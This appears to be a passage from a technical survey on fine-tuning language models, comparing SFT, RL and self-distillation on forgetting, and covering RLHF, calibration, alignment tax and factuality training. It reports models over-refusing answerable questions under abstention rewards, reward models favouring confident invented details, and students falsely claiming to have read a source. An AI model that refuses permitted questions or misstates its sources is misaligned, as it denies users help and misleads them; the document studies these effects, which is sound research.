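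SFT trains the model only on examples near 3.5. The model makes these more probable both by moving its new peak and by taking probability from its old one. By the time its overlap with the ideal new peak had risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.12.

RL trains on samples from the model itself. Samples from the old peak already fit the ideal model, so they caused little change and the old peak stayed largely intact. Samples from the new peak moved that peak towards 3.5.

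RL's advantage disappeared when the model started with only one peak, because it had to leave the old position to reach the new one. RL then lost slightly more overlap than SFT, 0.70 compared with 0.64. RL also began to forget when the new target was further away. A developer should therefore expect RL to protect less against forgetting if the model has hardly begun to learn the skill. The simulation is only an analogy, because real training on a new task doesn't normally sample answers to the old ones.

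### How fresh the answers have to be

Generating new answers at every training step takes a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues tested whether collecting the model's own answers once, before training, would be enough to limit forgetting. They sampled five answers per request from the starting model, kept the correct ones and ran SFT on them. Llama 3.2 1B still forgot severely, losing 34.6 points on other abilities after training on MMLU this way, compared with 28.9 after training on another model's answers.

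This is surprising, because in the toy task the ideal labels were also the starting network's own right answers, in their original proportions. The results probably differ because the toy task has only ten possible answers, so a sample represents the whole distribution well. A language model can write a correct answer in very many ways, and repeated training on a few of them can make those exact answers far too probable. The measured divergence fits this explanation, at 39.3 for the Llama model trained on its own stored answers and 4.1 for the one trained with RL.

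Replacing the answers before each pass through the data solved most of the problem. Qwen models trained this way matched or beat the new-task accuracy of ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting. A developer who can check answers automatically can therefore get much of RL's benefit with ordinary SFT software by repeatedly sampling answers, discarding the wrong ones, and training for one pass on the rest.

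### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues report that forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on requests from the new task. If so, a developer could estimate forgetting without testing every old ability. In the toy task, with about 500 runs per method, a curve fitted to this relationship accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The distance the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well, with an R² of 0.34 to 0.58 depending on the measure. In the language models, the R² for KL divergence was lower, at 0.71.

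Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship. Across 18 runs, the correlation between KL divergence and lost ability was 0.52 (R² = 0.27 for a linear fit), partly because they pooled three tasks with very different divergences. RL on Countdown produced a divergence of 70.6 in Llama 3.2 1B with no loss, while SFT on MMLU produced a divergence of 9.2 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and a loss of 11.9 points. Within each task, the correlations calculated from their figures are 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. These correlations are rough, with only six runs per task, and mostly reflect the difference between RL and the two kinds of SFT. Of the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger divergence often caused less forgetting.

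KL divergence is therefore more useful for comparing runs on one task than for setting a limit that applies to every task. Even those comparisons call for caution because, according to *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), limiting divergence on the new task's requests protects an old task only if the two sets of requests are similar enough. For example, a model trained on chemistry questions can stay close to its original behaviour on them and still change how it replies in French.

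Model size may also affect the relationship between divergence and forgetting. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that safety and helpfulness scores fell as divergence grew, but less in larger models. In Shenfeld and colleagues' SFT runs on chemistry, however, models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights forgot the same amount for a given level of new skill.

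Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with either SFT or RL. They identified the attention heads, the small units that move information between tokens, that the model used to answer the questions before and after training. The original model used 297 heads. The SFT model still used about 52% of these, and the RL model about 68%. SFT learned the new task faster, but RL kept more of the earlier abilities, even though its outputs had moved further from the original model's in KL divergence.

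This result shows that KL divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting, but it isn't a direct test of the rule in *RL's Razor*. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured divergence on the old tasks instead of the new one. Their RL run also started from the SFT model, so they compared SFT with SFT followed by RL. The RL stage may have brought some of the original heads back into use, but the search for heads could also give different results each time it is run. Repeating the search on an unchanged model would show how much its results vary.

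### How much the learning rate explains

How much a model forgets during SFT depends heavily on the training settings. When Chen and colleagues varied the learning rate for SFT on a model's own stored answers, a low rate reduced forgetting, but the new-task score stayed below that reached with a high rate, even after more passes over the data. Joshi and colleagues used smaller batches as well as a lower rate in the retuned runs described in the previous section, and their models avoided most of the forgetting while still learning the new task.

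Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, tested more directly how training on its own text affects a model. They trained a small student model to match a larger teacher's next-token probabilities, and varied only whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text.

With Llama models, the learning rate affected forgetting far more than whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. The student's average score on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at 5 × 10⁻⁵. On the Countdown puzzle, students trained on the teacher's text forgot slightly less than those trained on their own text in nearly every matched comparison, although training on their own text helped students solve harder versions of the puzzle.

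These experiments don't show that RL and SFT forget equally. The student was trained on the teacher's full probabilities at every token, whereas ordinary SFT trains on a single fixed wording. The teacher also came from the same model family, so its text may have been fairly close to the student's own. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the SFT learning rate from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵, along with the batch size, and RL still forgot less.

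RL therefore probably has a real advantage, but a smaller one than comparisons with badly tuned SFT suggest. The advantage should be largest when the example answers differ most from the model's own. This would fit the steep losses in mathematics, where a 3-billion-weight Qwen model was trained to copy solutions by DeepSeek R1. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show that entirely correct examples can cause forgetting if training also fits their style.

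### Learning from example answers without a reward

Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT) lets a model train on its own text when the developer has example answers but no way to score new ones. Shenfeld and colleagues introduced it in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. It uses two copies of one model, a student that sees only the request and a teacher that also sees the example answer. Each training step has four parts:

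1. The student writes its own answer to the request.
2. The teacher reads the request and the example, with an instruction to respond in its own way. It then gives its probabilities for each next token along the student's answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights move a small part of the way towards the student's, typically 1–5%.

The slow update in the last step matters because a frozen teacher can't improve and one that copies the student at every step makes training unstable.

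The method can also be understood as RL with a reward that the model supplies itself. For an answer y to request x, with example c, the reward is

log π(y | x, c) − log π(y | x).

The reward is positive when seeing the example makes the answer more probable. This works only if the teacher, which is the same model with the example in view, is competent and close to the original model. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems alone and all of them when it could see the example answers. The teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT on the same examples.

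The table gives accuracy on each new skill, followed by the average score on six older benchmarks.

| Training | Chemistry / old abilities | Tool use / old abilities | Medicine / old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT, then repair | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

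In the repair stage, the SFT model answers general requests and is trained to match the original model's probabilities on those answers. This recovered 45% to 81% of the loss without reducing the new skill by more than 0.2 points, so it is useful for a model that SFT has already damaged.

Models trained with SDFT learned more than those trained with SFT and lost at most one point on average. Instruction following declined more, with the IFEval score falling from 74.3 to 66.8 after chemistry training. When Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model all three skills in turn, it kept the earlier skills with SDFT, but with SFT it began losing each skill as soon as training on the next one started.

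Shenfeld and colleagues selected each method's settings by new-task score alone, so their comparison may exaggerate how much forgetting SFT must cause. Selecting the SFT settings by performance on old tasks as well might narrow the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning.

SDFT has a clearer advantage when the training examples omit the reasoning. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, which normally writes out long reasoning before it answers, on medical examples that contained none. SFT shortened its responses by 29% and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. SDFT shortened them by 9% and raised accuracy to 43.7%.

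### Learning from error messages

Self-distillation can also use feedback on a failed attempt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The model writes a program, and the software runs it and returns any error message. A second copy of the model reads that message, along with a successful attempt if there is one, and recalculates the probability of each token in the original program. Training lowers the probability of the tokens that look mistaken in light of this feedback. GRPO, by contrast, gives every token in a failed program the same penalty.

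Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on competitive programming problems and tested it on three other benchmarks, one of which has two parts.

| Training | Programming | Average of other tests | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 43.5 | 13.7 |
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 42.7 | 41.4 | 8.9 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 | 10.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 42.4 | 11.1 |

SDPO learned the most and forgot the least, although the three trained models' averages are within a point of each other. It reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. All three methods reduced the creative-writing score, SDPO by 19% and SFT by 35%, so training a model on its own text doesn't fully protect its writing ability.

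### A theory of what gets overwritten

In *Learning without Overwriting*, Uemura and Suzuki (2026) explain mathematically why self-distillation can cause less forgetting than SFT. They represent reasoning as a route through a network of points, where each point is a step, such as an equation. Most moves between points are routine, like rearranging an equation, but a few essential moves lead to a new idea. SFT trains the model on every move in an example solution. In self-distillation, the teacher receives a hint that lists only the essential moves. Uemura and Suzuki prove that training then changes the model's choices only at the points where those moves begin.

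SFT causes forgetting when solutions to the new task require different routine steps from solutions to the old one. Suppose a model solves an old problem 95% of the time, using ten equally likely solution paths, four of which conflict with the new task. With enough SFT on the new task, the probability of those four paths approaches zero, and under the theory the success rate on the old problem is at most 0.6 × 95% = 57%. With self-distillation, the model keeps all ten paths.

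This result relies on the strong assumption that two tasks never conflict over an essential move. Self-distillation changes only essential moves, so the assumption rules out the conflicts that could make it forget. Under the theory, self-distillation also preserves the model's existing mistakes in routine moves, whereas SFT can correct those mistakes.

Uemura and Suzuki tested the idea by training Qwen3-1.7B first on algebra and then on probability problems. Its algebra performance fell sharply with SFT but held steady with self-distillation. However, they also capped the divergence between the teacher with and without the hint at 0.1. This cap would itself limit forgetting, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the hints.

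### Truthfulness after training

These studies measure retained ability, and most don't report how often the trained models hallucinate. The closest evidence is their scores on TruthfulQA, the multiple-choice test of common misconceptions. In the SDFT experiments, the original model scored 47.9. SFT lowered this to between 36.8 and 39.8, depending on the new skill, while SDFT kept it between 46.5 and 47.3. This suggests that a method that preserves abilities can also preserve resistance to common misconceptions. But the test doesn't show how often a model invents facts when it writes freely, or whether it would admit not knowing something. RL with a right-or-wrong reward could preserve every benchmark score and still make a model guess more, since a lucky guess earns the full reward.

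Self-distillation can also teach a model to make false statements about its sources. The teacher is given a document or an example, so it sometimes begins an answer with words such as "Based on the text". The student can learn to write the same words when it has no text. Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed these openings by ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training, but that doesn't test whether the student makes other claims about a source it never saw.

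### Conditions that favour each method

A sensible first step is to run SFT at several learning rates and test the model's old abilities, because SFT takes the fewest resources and may cause little forgetting. If the model still forgets too much, the choice of method depends on what the developer has available.

**If a program can check answers**, RL is a good choice as long as the model already succeeds some of the time. If every answer in a group fails, GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. RL can also take a lot of compute. Shenfeld and colleagues sampled 64 answers per request in *RL's Razor*, while SDFT needs one. SFT on the model's own correct answers, resampled before each pass, is a compromise that takes less compute.

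When there are example answers but no checker, SDFT suits models that can learn well from an example in the prompt. On chemistry, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model but beat it by four points at 7 billion parameters and seven points at 14 billion. It took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT.

SFT is usually necessary when the skill is far from anything the model does now, because methods that rely on the model's own answers have little to build on. For example, Shenfeld and colleagues found it difficult to use SDFT to make a model write out its reasoning if it didn't already do so. The developer can teach the basic behaviour with a short SFT run, then switch to RL once the model produces some correct answers.

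## Training on human preferences

Reinforcement learning (RL) with an automatic reward works only where a program can check the answers. For summaries, advice and most other writing, developers instead ask people which of several answers they prefer and train the model on their choices. This makes models far more useful, but its effect on truthfulness is mixed. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early example, made up information less often than the pretrained GPT-3 but more often than a version trained only on example answers. Preference training also weakened some of its reading and translation abilities, but OpenAI reversed most of this loss by mixing pretraining text into the training.

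### From example answers to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the feedback.

1. Contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers used them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This dataset covered about 13,000 requests.
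2. For about 33,000 requests, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst.
3. The researchers trained a reward model, itself a language model with 6 billion weights, to give higher scores to the answers that people had ranked higher.
4. The SFT model wrote new answers to about 31,000 requests. An RL algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) made high-scoring answers more probable, with a KL penalty on drift from the SFT model.

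A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. For each pair, the reward model minimises

−log σ( r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer) ),

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer. A gap of 0 means 50%, and a gap of 1 means 73%. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same formula but replaces r with β × log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ), where π₀ is the starting model, so it needs no separate reward model.

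The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. To save money, the researchers had only one person label most comparisons, so a second person would have reversed about a quarter of the choices the reward model learned from.

### Fewer inventions than GPT-3, more than SFT alone

Ouyang and colleagues measured hallucination in the faithfulness sense. They gave the models tasks based on a supplied text, such as summarising an article, and contractors marked whether each output contained information that was not in the text. OpenAI's announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, gives results for all three stages, combined across model sizes.

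| Model | Outputs with invented information | TruthfulQA score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 0.224 |
| SFT only | 7.8% | 0.206 |
| InstructGPT | 17.2% | 0.413 |

The paper's text puts InstructGPT's rate at 21% instead of 17.2%. Both figures are about half of GPT-3's rate and more than twice the rate for SFT alone. The comparison with GPT-3 is evidence that the whole process reduced hallucination, but SFT alone reduced it more. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback, though people often cite it as evidence that such feedback reduces hallucination.

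The RL stage may not have caused the rise from 7.8% shown in the table. The SFT-only model made 16 passes over the example answers, while InstructGPT started from a separate SFT run with two passes and some pretraining text mixed in. Longer outputs also have more room for unsupported details. Still, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to the SFT-only model's, so higher approval didn't require fewer invented details.

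The models rank differently on TruthfulQA, which tests them on common misconceptions without supplying a text. SFT brought no improvement, while InstructGPT scored almost twice as high as GPT-3. Developers could therefore draw opposite conclusions about the RL stage depending on whether they want a model to summarise documents or answer general questions.

Some TruthfulQA results also depend on how often a model declines to answer. In one test, Ouyang and colleagues told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain. The largest model trained with plain PPO then avoided false statements on 87.9% of questions, but only 38.2% of its answers were both true and informative.

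### Benchmark losses and their repair

Plain PPO lowered scores on several public benchmarks. The table shows scores for the largest models, which have 175 billion weights, with worked examples in the prompt. The last column is for InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with pretraining text mixed in.

| Test | GPT-3 | Plain PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, reading | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
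| DROP, reading with arithmetic | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC, conversational reading | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, common sense | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The researchers countered this forgetting with a form of replay, combining each PPO update with ordinary next-token training on text from GPT-3's pretraining data. They used eight times as many pretraining examples as RL answers, which doubled the training time. Contractors rated the resulting answers about as highly as those from the model trained without replay.

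The repair looks weaker when the prompt contains no worked examples. Without examples, InstructGPT scored 15.2 on DROP and GPT-3 scored 27.5, a gap of 12.3 points. With four examples, the gap was 1.9 points. The score measures word overlap with a short reference answer, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences can lose points even when it has found the right number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends this comparison to check whether training has erased an ability or only suppressed it. If a few examples in the prompt restore the ability, it was only suppressed. By that test, InstructGPT had kept most of its ability on DROP.

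Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well than adding pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty on their smallest model to 100 times its usual strength, which sharply reduced the reward but didn't restore the DROP and SQuAD scores. Here they penalised drift from the original GPT-3, not from the SFT model, so the more likely reason for the failure is that the penalty covered only answers to customers' requests, which differ from the benchmark questions.

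### How a confident error wins the comparison

A rater would need to look up every date and job title to know which of two biographies is more accurate. Few have the time, and some lack the expertise. But raters can easily see which answer is clearer and more detailed, so a reward model trained on their choices learns to reward those qualities. Ouyang and colleagues also put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness during training and reversed that priority only for the final evaluation.

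Suppose one answer contains three true statements, and another contains the same three plus two invented ones. Raters who miss the inventions choose the fuller answer 80% of the time, while raters who spot them choose it 10% of the time. If 30% of raters spot them, the fuller answer wins

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59%

of comparisons. The reward model learns a gap of ln(0.59/0.41) = 0.36 in favour of the answer with the inventions. To reverse the sign, more than 43% of raters would have to spot them.

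Optimisation then exaggerates this small majority if the KL penalty is weak. If the two answers start out equally likely, the fuller one ends with a probability of 59% at β = 1 and 97% at β = 0.1. Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02, at which the shorter answer would have almost no probability. Real training stops well short of this optimum but moves in the same direction. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, optimising a learned reward typically improves the real objective at first and then makes it worse.

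Raters' instructions can also make a model more cautious. The InstructGPT researchers told their contractors to reward humility, and they suspect this is why the model claimed that nobody could accurately predict what a cannonball would do to a pumpkin. But when a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model said that some experts believe it helps the brain leave its meditative state. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of training requests with false premises. Neither answer reflects how much the model knew, so telling raters to reward humility isn't enough.

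### Confidence before and after preference training

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Pretrained models usually have a low error on multiple-choice questions, where confidence is the probability the model gives to the chosen letter.

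In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) found calibration errors of 14% to 20% in several models after preference training. They attribute this to preference collapse, in which a model favours one answer more strongly than people did, as in the example where a 59% majority became a probability of 97%. This carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts too much probability on one letter whether or not it is right.

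Human preferences are probably not the only cause of overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction tuning also damages calibration, even when accuracy improves. It also cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. Part of the overconfidence may therefore come from the chat format.

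Overconfidence undermines any rule for when to abstain. With a three-point penalty for errors, a model that is 90% confident but right only 70% of the time would pass the 75% threshold and answer. It would then average 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points per question, while abstaining would score zero.

Xiao and colleagues reduced the calibration error to between 2.4% and 6.5% by fine-tuning the models again on questions and answers from the relevant field. This mainly lowered the models' confidence in wrong answers. For models that need more training to reach higher accuracy, they add a second term to the loss. They group the training questions by the model's confidence, calculate the accuracy of each group, and train the model to bring its confidence closer to that accuracy. According to their theory, a model can remain calibrated up to a certain level of accuracy, beyond which improving either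 calibration or accuracy worsens the other.

They report that the models kept their language and knowledge abilities, but any further fine-tuning needs the usual tests of forgetting. The results also concern the probabilities of single letters, so they don't show whether a model writing a paragraph would tell the user it was unsure.

### Averaging the weights from before and after

Most developers can't copy OpenAI's repair, because they don't have the pretraining data of the model they are adapting. Weight averaging needs only two saved copies of the model, one from before RLHF and one from after it. Each weight in the blend is

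(1 − α) × weight before RLHF + α × weight after RLHF,

with α between 0 and 1. If a weight moved from 0.50 to 0.60 during RLHF, its value at α = 0.4 is 0.54. At α = 0, the developer has the earlier model, with its abilities intact and none of the gain in reward. At α = 1, the model has the full gain and the full loss. Values in between give up some reward to recover some ability, and a developer can try many of them without further training.

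In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested how training on human preferences affected OpenLLaMA-3B's other abilities. They started with a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) version of the model. In each round, they had the model write 32 answers to each request and trained it on the one that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, reading and translation scores fell steadily, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

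Every remedy tested reduced this alignment tax but also lowered the reward. Averaging gave a better balance than nearly all the others, including early stopping, LoRA and penalties on changes to the weights. Replaying pretraining text did better than averaging on reading but worse on common sense and translation, even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. The replayed text was still only about 0.03% of the model's original pretraining text, so it may not have covered some abilities at all.

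The researchers suggest that averaging works because the two versions share basic features, such as representations of words, which help with both old and new tasks. When they averaged only the lowest third of the model's layers, both the reward and the benchmark scores improved. They therefore developed a version that chooses a separate α for each third. This version raised the reading score of Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO, from 37.5 to 38.9 and its win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%.

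Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2 and report that it reduces the alignment tax without reducing alignment. This is surprising, since by their formula the blend keeps only a fifth of the change that RLHF made. Their benchmarks cover reading, common sense and translation, so they don't measure whether a blend hallucinates less than either of the models it combines. A developer should therefore test several values, including 0.2, and measure both hallucination and reward at each.

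### The alignment tax in newer and larger models

The alignment tax persists, but recent evidence suggests that it can fall almost entirely on one kind of task. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with DPO and an added SFT term that keeps the preferred answers probable. Most of the training pairs favoured a long, detailed answer over a shortened version without its numbers and dates. Yuan tested the model on three tasks involving company filings and averaged the results over eight training runs.

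| Task | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Extracting a company, section and date | −0.55 points |
| Writing a structured call to a software tool | −3.52 points |
| Replying with one of five fixed labels | −30 points |

The label task suffered most, perhaps because it differs most from the long answers that the training favoured, but three tasks are too few to be sure. The damage also went beyond formatting, since wrong answers kept increasing after malformed outputs peaked partway through training and began to decline.

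Strict grading would have understated accuracy on the extraction task. Partway through training, accuracy under strict grading was 61.6% because the models had begun to write "1" where the reference answer was "Item 1". When Yuan counted the two as equivalent, accuracy was 98.8%. Some published measurements of the tax may include similar grading errors.

Sources disagree about how β affects the tax. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises lowering β to reduce the tax, but Lin and colleagues found that a larger KL penalty partly reduced forgetting under PPO. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports that under DPO, the loss of ability doesn't rise or fall steadily with β and can change abruptly and persist. Testing several values is safer than assuming that a higher or lower one will protect the model.

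Using a larger model doesn't by itself prevent losses in test performance. In the InstructGPT table, plain PPO lowered the scores of the largest GPT-3 model more than those of the two smaller ones on all five tests. On SQuAD, the losses were 10.8 points at 1.3 billion weights, 10.0 at 6 billion and 17.8 at 175 billion. The researchers tried only two learning rates for the largest model, so poorer tuning may account for some of the difference. Mixing in pretraining text removed the SQuAD loss for the largest model as well.

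However, *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early study in which RLHF improved nearly every language benchmark and was compatible with specialised skills such as programming. The alignment tax therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the model. Yuan's result comes from one small model, so it can't establish how large the tax is in today's leading systems. Outsiders would need the versions from before and after preference training to measure it, and companies rarely release both for their largest models.

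### Preference pairs chosen for accuracy

If raters can't check facts, a developer can have software compare the answers instead. In FactTune, which Tian and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model writes several answers to each request, and software checks each claim in them against a reference. The answer with the larger share of supported claims becomes the preferred one in each pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs.

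Lin, Gao and colleagues, in *FLAME* (2024), applied the idea to both SFT and DPO after observing that standard alignment often produced more false statements. Their method works as follows:

1. A classifier separates requests for facts from other requests, such as those for creative writing.
2. For factual requests, SFT uses answers that the pretrained model wrote itself. For the others, it uses answers written by people.
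3. For DPO, the developers rank answers to factual requests by the share of supported claims, and add other pairs ranked by how well the answers follow instructions.

The model's own answers matter because training on unfamiliar facts can cause hallucination. The researchers found that more factual training text didn't necessarily make a model more factual. Preference pairs that favoured answers written using retrieved documents made the model hallucinate more than SFT did. Those answers were more accurate, but they probably contained facts the model hadn't learned, so DPO trained it to state such details without the supporting documents.

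Ranking by the share of supported claims also favours short answers, since an answer with three supported claims out of three ranks above one with nine out of ten. The pairs that reward following instructions are meant to keep answers useful.

Later tests have been less favourable. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods of factuality training but didn't fully succeed with any. They rebuilt FLAME with 70-billion-weight models. Its accuracy score on biographies was 54.2, higher than the published 47.9, but its answers won only 37.7% of comparisons with those of a conventionally aligned model, against 51.2% in the original study. FLAME therefore improved accuracy but made answers less helpful, a loss the original results didn't show. Amatya and colleagues had to replace reward models and a judge that were unavailable,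 which may account for part of the difference.

They also applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared them on the same four tests. Apart from two results on long answers, no method did significantly better than the original model. This is strong evidence that adding such training to a finished chat model doesn't bring an easy gain. It is weaker evidence against FLAME as a replacement for ordinary alignment, because the Llama model had already been through SFT and preference training.

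Changing the judge or the source of evidence affected the scores more than any training method did. The usual metrics also give credit for true claims that are irrelevant to the request. When Amatya and colleagues excluded irrelevant claims, the share of supported claims fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that produced long answers.

Another method, described by Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, corrects existing preference data before DPO begins. It labels each answer as factual or not, and reverses the preference if people chose a false answer over a factual one. It also gives extra weight to pairs in which only one answer is factual, and treats the rest as ordinary DPO would. With Qwen3-8B, the hallucination rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4%, and the researchers report improvements in all seven models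 they tried, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters.

These gains are much larger than any Amatya and colleagues found on their shared tests, but the two studies used different data and measurements. Some of the training pairs contained errors that the researchers had inserted, and these may be easier to recognise than a model's own mistakes. A developer who tries the method should therefore test it on errors the original model made on its own, and check that the new answers contain as many correct and relevant claims as the old ones.

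## Rewarding true answers and admissions of ignorance

When software can check a model's answers, reinforcement learning (RL) can reward truthfulness directly. If only a correct final answer earns the reward, the model learns to guess rather than say "I don't know", because a guess is sometimes correct. If any answer without a detectable error earns the reward, including "I don't know", the model can make far fewer false statements and keep most of its other abilities. But rewards that allow abstention can teach a model to refuse almost everything, including questions it could answer.

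### When only correct answers count

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for the right final answer and 0 for anything else. They then gave the models questions that have no answer, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know. On a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% after, and the other three models refused 1% or less after training. None of the models had refused often before training, so the tendency that training removed was already weak.

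The remedy replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these versions, for example by deleting the starting number from a problem about consecutive integers. The table compares ordinary training with training on this mixture.

| Model | Refuses unanswerable word problems | Refuses unanswerable factual questions | GSM8K accuracy | AMC 2023 accuracy |
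|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The smallest model learned to refuse reliably only when unanswerable problems made up 30% of the data. Larger shares also reduced accuracy more. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

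The refusal rates on factual questions look better than they are, because all of those questions were unanswerable, such as "Where are all aliens located?", and all the answerable tests were in mathematics. A model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. Noticing that a math problem leaves out a number it needs is also a different skill from noticing that one doesn't know a fact, such as a singer's birthplace.

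For ordinary factual questions, the effect of a correct-only reward depends on how often the model abstained before training. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with this reward on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Both models stopped abstaining, and their accuracy rose by at least 14 points. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had abstained on 6.0% of the questions, and its share of wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had abstained on 32.5%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63.0%, which a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed.

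### False statements inside correct answers

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and RL usually rewards the whole text based only on the final answer. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a model that places Mount Everest in Arizona in its reasoning, then retracts the claim and reaches the right answer. The reward makes the entire text more probable, including the claim about Arizona.

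Atmakuru and Goyal measured this effect in six open models from the Qwen3 and Olmo families. They trained the models on trivia questions and on questions about stories that the models had learned through continued pretraining. GPT-4.1-mini picked out false statements from the reasoning behind correct answers and turned each into a four-option question, with the statement as one option. They then tested copies of the model saved at different points in training on these questions.

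After a false statement appeared in a rewarded answer, models picked it 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For false statements that models made about questions kept out of training, the increase was only 0.17 points. Retracting a statement gave almost no protection, since models memorised retracted statements about as strongly as the rest, with a difference of at most 0.18 points. The memorised falsehoods remained after a second pass through the data.

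Harder questions had stronger lasting effects, possibly because the researchers used GRPO, which calculates an answer's advantage by subtracting its group's average reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0. If one answer in a group of eight is right, its advantage is (1 − 0.125)/0.33 = 2.65. If seven are right, each has an advantage of 0.38. Training therefore reinforces the only right answer to a hard question, including any false statements in its reasoning, seven times as strongly as each right answer to the easier one.

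A KL penalty reduced the effect by only 0.52 points in the story experiment. Training also made models less likely to reject the falsehoods. After training rewarded the false statement, models chose "None of the above" 7.23 points less often when it was the correct option.

The multiple-choice test compares each false statement only with other false ones, so it doesn't show whether a model would now choose the falsehood over the truth, or write it in a free answer. But the probability of generating the rewarded falsehoods also rose, and training has many falsehoods it could reward, because 27% to 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false statement. Accuracy on unseen questions improved during the same training, so an accuracy test wouldn't reveal that the training had reinforced falsehoods.

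One possible remedy is to give credit to individual parts of the reasoning, as *FARCA* (2026) does. It reports average gains of 1.75 and 2.21 points over the strongest competing method on four hallucination benchmarks, with two 3-billion-weight models. However, Atmakuru and Goyal point out that penalising every false statement might suppress the habit of proposing an idea and then rejecting it, which helps models solve mathematics problems.

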